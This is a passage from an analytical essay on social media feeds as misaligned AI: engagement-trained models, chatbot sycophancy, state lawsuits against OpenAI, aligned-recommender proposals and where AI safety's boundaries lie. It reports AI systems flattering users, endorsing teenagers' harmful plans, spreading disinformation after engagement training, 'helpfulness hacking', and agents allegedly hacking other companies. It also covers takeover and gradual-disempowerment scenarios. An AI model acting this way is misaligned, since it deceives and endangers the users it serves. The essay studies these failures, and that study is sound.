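| Contests won against the untrained model | – | 57.5% | – | 52.4% |
| Posts containing disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The paper's summary reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Those figures are for Qwen alone, and the 7.5% is the difference between winning 57.5% of contests and winning half. Llama's posts also became more popular, but its disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose in both models, by fewer than four posts in a thousand.

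El and Zou ran similar contests for sales pitches and election messages. Across all three tasks and two training methods, nine of ten averaged comparisons in their summary showed more misbehaviour after training, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. In the election task, disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4% of Llama's messages. They checked one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 cases. This shows that the model had become somewhat more persuasive to real readers, but it doesn't show that real readers reward lies. The experiment supports the prediction as a tendency, though Llama's social media posts show that it doesn't always hold.

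### Signs in real conversations

Researchers have also begun to measure flattery by chatbots and dependence among their users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites many of these studies, but it is an accusation, so the selection is skewed toward alarming ones.

The *Washington Post* analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That is suggestive, but the right answer to many questions is yes. A better test is whether a chatbot will approve of something plainly bad for the user. When the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as distressed teenagers, chatbots supported dropping out of school 40% of the time. They supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without human contact 90% of the time.

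On dependence, the complaint cites a four-week MIT Media Lab study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on chatbots. This may be because lonely people chat more, a problem that also affects surveys of teenagers on Instagram. In April 2026, researchers at Drexel University reported that teenagers writing online about their use of AI companions described all six components of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse. People who post about a problem are more likely to have one, so the study shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. In a Florida Atlantic University study that HealthDay covered in May 2026, 23% of teenagers who used chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured, and 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm.

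These findings resemble the complaints about social media, but they don't show that training on approval was the cause. A chatbot may agree with a teenager because it learned from thumbs-ups, because it imitates sympathetic conversations in its initial training text, or because nobody tested it with teenagers. OpenAI also retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* notes that the lawsuit blames that version for many of the incidents it describes.

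### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

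The states' account of the cause closely resembles the one in their earlier case against Meta. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. Florida goes furthest, alleging that OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature to prolong conversations because longer conversations supply training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions.

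OpenAI's account of April 2025 contradicts this, and its quick withdrawal of the update supports that account, since a company that wanted the flattery would hardly have removed it within days. But even if the states are wrong about the motive, they could still be right that there was pressure towards flattery. OpenAI judged the update partly by ratings and usage, and a company that keeps whichever version scores best on these may end up with a flattering chatbot without intending to.

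OpenAI answers that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that it wants rules for the entire industry. It says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. Haidt and Rausch estimate that American teenagers spend far longer on Instagram, about an hour a day. But a low average doesn't rule out a badly affected minority. If 95% of teenagers used ChatGPT for eight minutes a day and 5% used it for two hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes.

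The allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that this version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections didn't work as intended. The states seek penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and also accuse OpenAI of losing control of AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reports that the suits would bar the company from developing self-improving models without safeguards. The claims about flattery and hacking need separate evidence, even when they appear in the same complaint.

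Three weeks before the eight suits, Tom Siegel, who founded Google's trust and safety team, warned that AI companies were repeating the mistakes of the social media era and might harm children even more. He called for a slowdown in AI development. In Claims Journal's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media* (2026), he lists risks from suicide and psychosis to "cognitive offloading", in which people think less critically because they rely on AI for answers. Google replied that its AI search features help young people learn and that parents can block the search engine. OpenAI said it identifies underage users with several signals, which it keeps improving.

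Siegel worked at Google for 15 years, so his judgement of how companies behave deserves some weight. But the comparison includes problems other than misaligned optimisation. A chatbot that correctly writes a pupil's essay on request may weaken the pupil's thinking without flattering anyone, and weak age checks fail to keep children out.

### How chatbots differ from feeds

A company that sells advertising in a feed earns more from each extra minute of attention. A ChatGPT subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a hundred, and every answer uses the company's computing power. This weakens the incentive to prolong conversations but doesn't remove it, because people who enjoy a chatbot are more likely to keep paying for it. The incentive returns in full if the company sells advertisements or runs a feed. Five months after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI launched Sora, which recommends videos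 based on what people have already engaged with. O'Brien reports that the company promised to poll users periodically about their well-being and to favour posts from friends.

A feed can also only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot writes replies to one person's hopes and fears, so it could exploit a private weakness that no post addresses. This makes the likeness between feeds and chatbots stronger for harm to a vulnerable child than for polarisation. A chatbot that agrees with a partisan may harden that person's views, as in Williams and colleagues' political setting, but it doesn't spread the person's anger to friends or reward politicians for provoking it.

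The biggest difference from social media is that developers can tell a chatbot in words how to behave. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery overnight by rewriting its instructions, but nobody can instruct a model that predicts clicks to stop exploiting envy. Written rules also give outsiders a standard to compare a chatbot's behaviour with. They don't guarantee good behaviour, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the update and El and Zou's models were told to be truthful. The rules can also be bad. Reuters revealed in 2025 that an internal Meta policy allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, a failure that can be explained by the policy itself without any proxy.

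### Did feeds help anyone see it coming?

*On AI and Children* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, observes that the first harms of language models to society were teenage suicides, not the cyberattacks and biological weapons that AI safety researchers had focused on. That is a reasonable criticism of the field's priorities, but some researchers had foreseen the mechanism behind these harms.

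Williams and colleagues are the clearest example of researchers who foresaw the failure in chatbots partly by drawing on work on social media feeds. Two of them, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had earlier simulated recommender systems that shifted users' preferences. The group's 2024 paper cites that work, along with simulations by Krueger's team and by Kasirzadeh and Evans. They also note that recommender systems already learn from live users, and predict that similar commercial incentives will shape how language models are trained.

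Other researchers recognized that chatbots might learn to flatter users without relying on the example of social media feeds. Williams and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 that had already found sycophancy in language models, and OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. Anyone who thought about rewarding a machine for human approval could have worked out that it might learn to flatter. Feeds made the idea more believable by providing an example with billions of users.

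Knowing about the likeness didn't prevent the failure either. If jasmi.news is right to call it prophetic, Altman's remark that feeds are misaligned came before OpenAI released the update. OpenAI could have learned a more specific lesson from feeds, that a short test of what people like can't show what they will later regret. Narayanan made the same criticism of Meta's brief experiments in his New Mexico testimony. OpenAI drew that lesson only after the rollback, when it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

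## Should alignment researchers spend their time on feeds?

Work on feeds can help align other AI systems, a benefit called spillover. For example, Williams and colleagues drew partly on simulations of feeds when they warned that chatbots could learn to manipulate the few users who are susceptible. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon had earlier made spillover their main argument in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, which they wrote for effective altruists, people who try to work out where an extra hour or dollar does the most good.

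### The case for feeds

Vendrov and Nixon use "aligned recommender" to mean one that shows people what they would want with more information and more time to think. A user might tell it in ordinary language that they want to get fit or see more of their friends, and it would adjust its recommendations.

Vendrov and Nixon argued that aligning a feed involves many of the same problems as aligning a very capable AI. Both must learn complicated values from limited human feedback, explain their choices, and withstand attack. Feeds are already under constant attack from intelligence agencies trying to sway elections and companies trying to push their websites up the rankings. Researchers working on feeds could also quickly see how an idea worked on millions of real people. Vendrov and Nixon expected early successes to attract more money and researchers.

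Vendrov and Nixon argue that companies have not already built aligned recommenders, despite their value, because the research is too risky for any one company to fund. Part of the risk, they say, is that its competitors would share the benefits. They guessed that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could bring aligned recommenders forward by three years. They also thought there was about a 30% chance that this picture was badly wrong.

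### A million years of healthy life

Vendrov and Nixon measured the direct harm in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, and assumed that poor recommendations made that time 1% worse:

2.4 billion hours a day ÷ 24 = 100 million years of use each year

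100 million × 1% = 1 million QALYs lost each year

This counts only how people feel while using the services. It leaves out political hatred and any illness that lasts after a teenager logs off, though Vendrov and Nixon thought such effects were probably larger.

They borrowed a figure of 3 billion QALYs a year for the risk from advanced AI from 80,000 Hours, which also estimated that doubling the work on alignment would reduce the risk by about 1%. They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the whole alignment problem. Multiplying that range by the 1% reduction gives a reduction in AI risk of 0.01% to 0.1%.

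They converted all this into 80,000 Hours' scores, which are logarithmic, so adding scores is like multiplying the quantities behind them.

| Reason to work on feeds | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct harm to users | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| Spillover to AI risk | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |

On the same scale, climate change scores 20 and AI risk itself scores 27, so feeds score near the top only because of the assumed spillover.

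The three-point lead is larger than the figures behind the scores support. Reducing a problem of 3 billion QALYs by 0.01% to 0.1% is worth between 300,000 and 3 million QALYs a year, about the same as the direct benefit. But 1 million QALYs and 3 billion are seven points apart on the scale, so each point is a factor of about three, and a three-point lead means a factor of about 30.

The value of the spillover also depends on the guess about overlap. Vendrov and Nixon could imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%, which would make the spillover worth anything from 30,000 to 27 million QALYs. Vendrov admitted to "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

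### How it could backfire

Vendrov and Nixon conceded that success in aligning feeds might make AI more dangerous. If people came to see their feeds as kind and reliable, they might trust AI with more important decisions, even though the methods that worked on feeds could fail on a more capable system. Few people see feeds that way yet, so nobody knows whether this would happen.

Their second worry was that a system able to turn anger down can also turn it up. Piccardi and colleagues later did both on X, using the same definition of a hostile post. Their third worry was that a partly aligned feed might suppress emotions that people ought to feel, such as anger at a genocide. A commenter thought they had underrated a fourth risk, that the work would speed up progress toward more capable AI.

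### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, the DeepMind researcher who doubts that recommenders plan, commented on the post that he had found four links offered as evidence of harm. Two led to news articles, which he disregards on principle. The other two led to studies, one about what users believed about Facebook's algorithm and one about phones, which might distract people through email as easily as through recommendations. He concluded that there might or might not be a serious problem.

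Shah argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody can be confident that a change will help. If a company trained its feed on users' considered judgements but collected too few of them, the system might learn that encouraging people is good and then encourage someone who is contemplating suicide. Or users might disown all their "unvirtuous fun" and then stop using the service because it had become dull. Shah also asked why altruists should expect to do better than a company's own staff, unless the company's incentives were causing real damage.

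In reply to the spillover argument, he said that anyone whose main aim is to align very capable AI should do whatever looks best for that, and he didn't expect it to be work on recommenders.

In October 2021 Vendrov added the note he had promised Shah about weak evidence, but said the main argument didn't depend much on those harms. He thought that even if feeds were doing no particular damage, some changes would probably be hugely beneficial, including ranking by users' considered judgements, letting people instruct a feed in ordinary language, and opening recommenders to outside researchers.

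Later evidence supports each of them in part. In the best test, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues slightly reduced partisan hostility but made people's reported experiences somewhat worse, the kind of mixed result Shah had warned about. The experiment found no change in what people knew about the news, though Shah had imagined that a feed designed to bridge divides might drop politics altogether and leave the public ignorant. The outsiders' rankings also kept people on X for longer than the company's own did, which is an answer to his question about altruists.

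### From alignment to feeds

Vendrov and Nixon later pursued their own proposal. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies usually correct a recommender. Staff notice a problem such as clickbait, pay people to label examples, train a model to recognise it, and rank such content lower. This works, but only on one problem at a time and often after the problem has spread. Staff are also most likely to notice what bothers people like themselves.

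The paper proposes several methods from alignment research that might do better. In inverse reward design, the machine treats the objective its designers wrote as evidence of what they want, and allows that they may have left something out. In active reward learning, it chooses the questions that will teach it the most about a person's preferences. A feed could also show people a summary of their past month's use and ask whether they are happy with it. The paper reports no test of these suggestions on a large feed.

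*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) treats alignment as one of several approaches, alongside fairness, well-being and human rights. It describes a method that could matter more for children than anything in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Some videos are harmless by themselves but dangerous in quantity to a vulnerable viewer, so Singh and colleagues trained a recommender with a penalty based on the users who receive the largest share of unhealthy material.

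To see why this helps, suppose dieting videos make up 2% of what each of nine girls sees and 60% of what the tenth girl sees. The average is 7.8%, which may not alarm anyone, and a system could lower it by showing all ten slightly fewer of these videos. A penalty on the worst-affected tenth of users would apply directly to the tenth girl's 60%. Singh and colleagues report that their method reduced unhealthy recommendations both on average and in the worst cases, but someone still has to decide which videos are unhealthy for which users.

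### Approval across political divides

The most widely adopted alternative to engagement is bridging, which rewards content that people on different sides of a divide both value. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) say the aim is to increase understanding and trust across divides without requiring everyone to agree. They draw on mediation, peacebuilding and political theory, among other fields, so bridging isn't mainly a product of alignment research.

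Its best-known use is Community Notes, the system that lets users of X attach corrections and context to posts. Contributors rate each proposed note, and an algorithm chooses which ones the public sees. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core, which predicts how user u will rate note n:

rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

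Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(u) is how generously this user rates notes. The last term represents how well the note fits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and the algorithm uses it as the note's score.

In a simplified, invented example, 90 raters come from one political side (f = 1) and 10 from the other (f = −1), μ is 0.4, and all the raters are equally generous.

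| | Rating from the 90 | Rating from the 10 | Plain average | Note's score, i(n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Note that both sides find helpful | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.3 |

The one-sided note would win a simple vote, but the algorithm scores the other one higher. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method under the project's original name, reports survey evidence that the method was better than a non-bridging one at choosing notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful. Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok have since adopted similar systems, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026). But these systems only decide which notes appear under posts, and the feed can still rank the posts by engagement.

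### From feeds to language models

Bridging is also the clearest case of a technique moving from social media to language models. Li and colleagues proposed training a model to write notes, with the predicted bridging score as its reward. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. It adapts the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, but bases the reward on whether people who usually disagree with each other would all approve.

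X has since built something close to this. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Grok language model that X's team trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. People still decide which notes appear, but in June 2026 the system that uses this model wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown to the public. Its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because the system deletes notes that are doing badly.

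But the reward is another proxy. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. They also fear that notes will become bland. Miller and colleagues measure success by contributors' ratings, which wouldn't reveal an error that convinced both sides. They cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but it dates from 2024, before X allowed AI to write notes.

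Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack a Community Note and another defend it while a human rater judges. This is a form of scalable oversight, which alignment researchers are developing so that people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Community Notes could be a good place to test it because human attention is already scarce there. De and colleagues studied 19,146 notes that an AI drafted and people then helped to revise. Human feedback made the notes more helpful, most of all when it challenged a draft's main claim. Yet these notes reached the public less often than those written by people or AI alone, and a major reason was that too few people took part.

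Work on feeds has therefore helped alignment research, but nothing so far seems to have solved even 1% of the alignment problem, let alone 10%. The largest transfer was from language models to feeds. Vendrov and Nixon listed understanding values expressed in ordinary language as a problem that work on recommenders might help solve. Developers of general-purpose language models made far more progress on it, and researchers then used those models to improve feeds, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

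### Could feeds make a catastrophe more likely?

Feeds might also deserve attention if they damage a society's ability to deal with its greatest dangers. Ovadya and Thorburn argue that climate change, pandemics and transformative AI all require cooperation, and that division makes cooperation harder. They say their diagram of how bridging might help society is speculative.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 10%, and that bad public debate accounts for a hundredth of that. If feeds cause a tenth of the damage to public debate, and better ranking would undo half of that damage, it would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points. In a world of 8 billion people, that is an expected 400,000 lives saved. But similar sums would justify work on schools, newspapers or election law. Experiments have also found that ranking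 has little or no effect on partisan hostility, so the share of the damage due to feeds could be much smaller than a tenth.

Kasirzadeh, who had earlier worked with Evans on simulated feeds that polarised their users, gives a more developed version of the argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Most accounts of AI existential risk describe a sudden, decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh proposes that AI could also cause a catastrophe gradually, as smaller harms accumulate and weaken society until an otherwise manageable shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

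She illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights make one another worse. AI agents inside recommender systems keep adapting to each person's reactions, and people can no longer tell real evidence from fake. The story shows how minor harms could combine, but it includes no estimate of how likely that is. Small harms don't always accumulate, and her diagram of the process includes partial recoveries. Feeds are also only one contributor, so improving them might leave most of the danger.

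Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they can't function without people. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over people's work, that pressure weakens, and institutions may drift away from what people want without any machine seizing power. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them, but such an idea might survive if AI systems can spread it by themselves.

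"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) cites recommendation algorithms as an example of technology that has already made content more addictive, and predicts that more capable AI will exploit human weaknesses more efficiently. But it argues that people lose influence mainly because institutions stop needing them, and a better feed wouldn't change that. It also argues that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this loss, so a feed that perfectly served its company could still contribute to it.

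Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. This is a little unfair to Kulveit et al., who write that societies slowly develop "cultural antibodies" to new technologies and explain why these may not develop in time. For instance, a company that profits from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and public opinion.

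The history of social media supports both sides. People fought back with campaigns, lawsuits and, in Australia, an age limit. But 13 years passed between Tristan Harris's presentation at Google and Meta's settlement with the states, and the settlement leaves personalised ranking on by default. A society that responds this slowly might cope with a gradual decline but not a rapid one.

The harm that feeds do to children counts for little in any of these arguments. A teenager's eating disorder is a serious injury, but it doesn't make human extinction noticeably more likely. The case for protecting children has to be based on the direct benefit to them.

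### The choice in 2026

Many people who worry about advanced AI now expect it within a few years, which weakens the case for working on feeds. Vendrov and Nixon hoped to bring aligned recommenders forward by three years. If companies would otherwise have built them by 2036, researchers might get them built by 2033, which is still too late if AI transforms society in 2030. Experiments are also slow. The results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge came out 18 months after it began changing people's feeds.

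Chatbots have also taken over the role Vendrov and Nixon had in mind for feeds. In 2019, researchers who wanted to study an influential AI system with a huge number of users had little choice but to study a recommender. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, which are much closer than recommenders to the systems alignment researchers fear. Shah's advice to work on the main problem directly is therefore more persuasive than when he gave it.

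Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon strengthen one argument for working on feeds. If governments must make major decisions about AI in the next few years, the quality of public debate matters most during those years, and a platform can change its ranking for everyone at once. But the known gains from better ranking are small.

The choice also depends on the researcher. Many of the people behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are political scientists, psychologists and specialists in social media. Few would otherwise have worked on controlling superintelligence, so their research on feeds takes very little effort away from alignment. For a machine-learning researcher who could do either, direct work on more capable systems is usually the better choice. The main exceptions are questions that are better studied on feeds than on chatbots, such as how a system that serves millions of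 people should combine the judgements of groups that distrust each other.

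## Where have researchers and institutions drawn the boundary of AI safety?

Machine-learning researchers can study social media feeds without deciding whether the work counts as AI safety, but funders, conference organisers and governments have to decide what an AI safety grant, workshop or institute is for. Most of the boundaries they have drawn exclude feeds, but for reasons that have little to do with whether the feeds are misaligned.

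### Safety and ethics

People who study harm from AI are usually sorted into two fields. AI safety is associated with robustness, alignment and catastrophe, and AI ethics with bias, privacy, accountability and the effects of systems already in use. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call this division a false binary, but they think it reflects a real disagreement. People in the safety camp generally expect that it will one day be possible to build AI agents that nobody can control, which makes most other harms look small to them. People in the ethics camp think the chance of this is negligible.

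Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Only 9.5% of these contained terms from both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

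Roytburg and Miller's headline figure of 83.1% seems to leave out authors with a mixed record, who make up 51% of the network. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that the figure for ethics was 68.2%. If there were 100 collaborations between the fields, those percentages would imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Collaborations within a field would then be 491 of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the headline figure exactly without counting any mixed-record authors.

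The divide between specialists is still real, since pairing them at random would keep only about half of their collaborations within one field. But it separates two minorities, and the majority have done at least a little of both. (An author needs only one term from the other list to count as mixed, so the majority may be less versatile than it looks.)

Other results in the study are weaker evidence of a split. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact depends on very few people, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random. Within five steps of co-authorship, they connected 16.9% of safety researchers with ethics researchers, but only 15.0% of ethics researchers with each other. The study also leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, and it can't detect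 people who read the other field's work without writing with its members.

Roytburg and Miller's lists of terms show why feeds are hard to classify. The ethics list includes "attention economy" and "political polarization", while the safety list includes "reward hacking" and "Goodhart's law", the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A paper arguing that a feed divides people by optimizing for a bad proxy could therefore belong to either field, depending on the wording of its abstract. Neither list mentions children, although the ethics list includes "vulnerable populations".

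### Broader definitions

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering long practised in aviation and medicine, and disputes the idea that it is mainly about human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI research with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and kept 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted data that make a program misclassify images. Others dealt with deliberate attacks or with robots that try dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included theoretical work on machines that rewrite their own code or resist correction.

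The review's method favoured this result to some extent, because a search for "robust" will find many papers on robust classifiers. The review did exclude papers that gave no clear safety motive, but it also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place, and its search ended in November 2023. It shows that peer-reviewed safety research covers many present-day problems, but it doesn't show that such problems dominate the field.

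Even this broad definition does little to bring social media feeds into AI safety. Its eight categories of risk describe how a system can go wrong rather than whom it might hurt. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers that covered a single application and offered no wider lessons. That rule would probably have excluded a study of Instagram and teenagers' sleep, but it could have admitted a general theorem about incomplete objectives, like the one that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated with content recommendation.

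Other definitions depend on whose intentions a system should follow. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, described AI safety to respondents as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following "the operator's intentions". A feed that divides a country with its operator's approval would meet the last of these criteria. 68% of respondents wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, but they might have answered differently if the definition had included harm to society.

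*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, deliberately draws the boundary more widely. The group comes from several camps and includes David Krueger, who had simulated a news feed that changed its users, and Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who wrote about bridging. They developed their fifteen proposals from conversations, mostly at a 2023 workshop run by Russell's centre at Berkeley. One proposal is to measure the impact of AI in social media and language models, and another is to develop language-model tools that reduce polarisation. The group dropped ideas that attracted little support, so work on polarisation evidently had some backing. None of the proposals' titles mentions children.

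### What governments include

In 2023, the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would test "emerging types of AI". Its scope was wide at first. An official introduction from the same year, quoted in *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), covered "future societal harms", including a system's psychological impacts, its influence on democracy and systemic discrimination.

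On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He added that risks might also come from AI models themselves, so the new name didn't exclude loss of control.

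Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the institute's new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the official 2023 introduction to the institute, though it may fairly describe the staff's work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the change might leave many harms unaddressed. He told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

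None of these statements mentions social media feeds. The institute's work on children concerns crime, especially AI-generated images of abuse, so a teenager who can't stop scrolling is outside its remit. Instagram recommending children to groomers is closer to that remit, because it helps people commit a crime the institute cares about. But an ordinary recommender makes the introduction unprompted, so the groomer doesn't have to misuse a powerful new model. Polarisation is further from the remit. Although Kyle promised protection from people who would use AI against Britain's "institutions, democratic values, and way of life", he was describing attackers, not companies trying to hold their users' attention.

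*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was advised by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, limits its scope by type of system. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and "emerging risks" at the frontier of what such systems can do. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. A social media feed's ranking model does only one task, so it falls outside the report's scope, but Bengio and colleagues say that researchers need to investigate the role of social media platforms in spreading AI-generated persuasion.

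The same kind of harm counts as an AI safety problem when it involves a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI products optimised for engagement can foster psychological dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs. They cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 490,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, but they acknowledge that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness. The evidence of harm is therefore no stronger for chatbots than for social media, and the boundary depends on the type of system.

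The contributors may still consider feeds harmful. Kasirzadeh, who was in the writing group, and Russell and Narayanan, who were senior advisers, have all written about the dangers of recommender systems. Bengio and colleagues present the narrow scope as a division of labour with bodies that study AI's wider effects, including a scientific panel set up by the United Nations.

The European Union's AI Act defines AI broadly enough to include systems that generate recommendations, so a feed can legally be an AI system. But most of the EU rules written for feeds are in the Digital Services Act of 2022. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including those from their recommender systems. These risks include harm to minors and to people's mental well-being, and damage to public debate and elections.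 The act therefore covers both of the harms at issue here, and regulators don't have to decide whether either is an alignment failure.

The AI Act might also apply to a feed that manipulates people. The 2021 proposal, as quoted by Fearnley and colleagues, would have banned certain systems "intended to distort human behavior" where physical or psychological harm was likely. This would have been hard to apply to a feed built only to raise viewing time. The final Act also covers some manipulative techniques that distort behaviour without anyone intending it, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

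### Psychological harm without systemic harm

Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York propose a boundary that would treat the two harms differently. They start from system safety, the engineering discipline that developed around nuclear power and aviation. There, risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and a system is safe if the risk is acceptable. Harm has traditionally meant physical damage to people, property or the environment.

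Fearnley and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for AI, but they don't want safety engineers to take on systemic harms such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. Such harms develop slowly, depend on politics and culture, and can't be identified by testing a system's outputs. If engineers were responsible for all of them, they would be responsible for almost every bad outcome. The researchers therefore add only psychological harm, which they define as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and leave systemic harms to AI ethics.

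Social media is the proposal's main precedent. The proposal cites Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological", and laws to protect children online that Australia and many American states have passed or proposed. It also cites research linking social media with depression, addiction and eating disorders. It calls this evidence ample, which is too generous if the evidence is meant to show causation. But the proposal doesn't depend on proof of causation, because engineers assess risks without waiting for proof of injury.

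They use a bow-tie diagram to show that engineers could assess psychological harm. An unwanted event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Engineers then add barriers that might prevent the event and controls that might limit the damage. The original example is a chatbot that produces abusive text, but the method would also suit a feed that shows a girl a hundred dieting videos in a week. One cause is an objective that rewards viewing time, and a cap on such videos would be a barrier. Disordered eating is a possible consequence, and an offer of help might limit it. A diagram for polarisation would be much harder to draw, because the consequences pass through other users, newspapers and elections.

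The proposal seems to cover harm to children. It would also cover the anger and sadness that hostile posts can cause, but not the damage that polarisation does to politics. Fearnley and colleagues count temporary anger and alienation as psychological harm, and Piccardi and colleagues found that changing the number of hostile posts in people's feeds changed how angry and sad they felt while scrolling.

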